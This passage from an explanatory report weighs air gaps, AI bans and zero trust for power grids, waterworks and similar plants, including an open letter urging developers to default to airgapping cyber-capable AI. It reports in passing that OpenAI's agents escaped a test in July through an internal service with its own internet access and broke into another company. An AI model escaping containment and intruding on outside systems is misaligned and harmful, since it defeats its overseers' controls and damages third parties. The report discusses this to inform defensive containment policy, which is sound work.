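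His argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone solving AI safety. He says engineers already know how to limit what a model can reach, while working out whether people can trust it is a research problem with no deadline. He also thinks ordinary defences used to work largely because a skilled person needed weeks to find one badly configured machine, and that AI has removed this delay.

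Vaughan's proposal has practical problems. Private lines between grid control centres still carry data both ways, so an intruder in one centre may be able to reach the next, and the lines need gateways and checks like any other connection. An emergency dispatch centre has to accept calls from the public. Vaughan answers the objection about cost by noting that power companies own so much unused optical fibre that they rent it out. That's a good answer for power companies, but a town like Braham has no such fibre. He also cites American reactors as a precedent for requiring a diode or an air gap, although the binding rule there mentions neither.

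The ban on AI goes further than it needs to. A model that only reads vibration data and predicts when a pump will fail can mislead the staff, but it can't open a valve. A narrower rule could ban models that can send commands and allow those that only read data. Vaughan's full proposal fits best where the possible loss is enormous and AI would save little, as in the safety systems of a large reactor.

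### Disconnecting AI models by default

In October 2026, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* called for isolating the AI itself. It recommends that organisations that develop, test or deploy AI models with cyber-attack abilities "initially default to airgapping" them. The letter, which has no legal force, also calls for an international body to set containment standards and collect reports of failures, which would eventually become public. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories, and Infocom, a Greek technology publication, later counted 499.

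Harm to outsiders is the best reason to support isolation. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, they broke into another company, which had no say in how OpenAI built its test. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on containment, for the same reason a waterworks does.

But disconnected models are less useful to defenders. Staff could carry a program's code to an isolated model and ask it to look for flaws, but the model couldn't watch a live network for intruders. For this reason, the letter treats air gaps as a starting point, and one task of the proposed body would be to standardise methods that allow more access. The letter describes airgapping as "disconnecting from the internet", which is looser than a strict air gap. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service that had its own internet access, so a developer who followed the letter would also have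 to disconnect every such service.

Whether isolation is worth its cost to a plant depends largely on the kind of AI the plant uses. A small neural network that chooses among 16 pump speeds can't attack computers, and the letter doesn't concern it. A general AI agent that can write programs and use a network probably could attack them. By default, such an agent could not control a plant remotely, but the proposed body might eventually accept a broker that passes only permitted pump speeds as one containment method.

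### Zero trust on ordinary days, isolation in a crisis

CISA's April 2026 guide promotes zero trust and warns against relying on air gaps alone. Three months later, the agency praised physical isolation. The two positions are compatible if zero trust protects the plant during normal operation and isolation is the plan for a crisis.

Zero trust has the stronger case when a plant needs its connections, because an intruder may use a route the owner deliberately built. For instance, an engineer's workstation must sometimes reprogram a PLC, and a firewall will allow this. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* argues that buyers should ask suppliers for evidence of how their products limit this kind of write access and what happens when a gateway fails or a screen shows false readings.

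The weakness of zero trust is that its checks need working servers. If those servers run in a supplier's cloud, step 3 of the isolation plan cuts the operators off from their own login system. A full isolation test should include logging in as a new operator, because people who are already logged in may not notice that the login service is unreachable.
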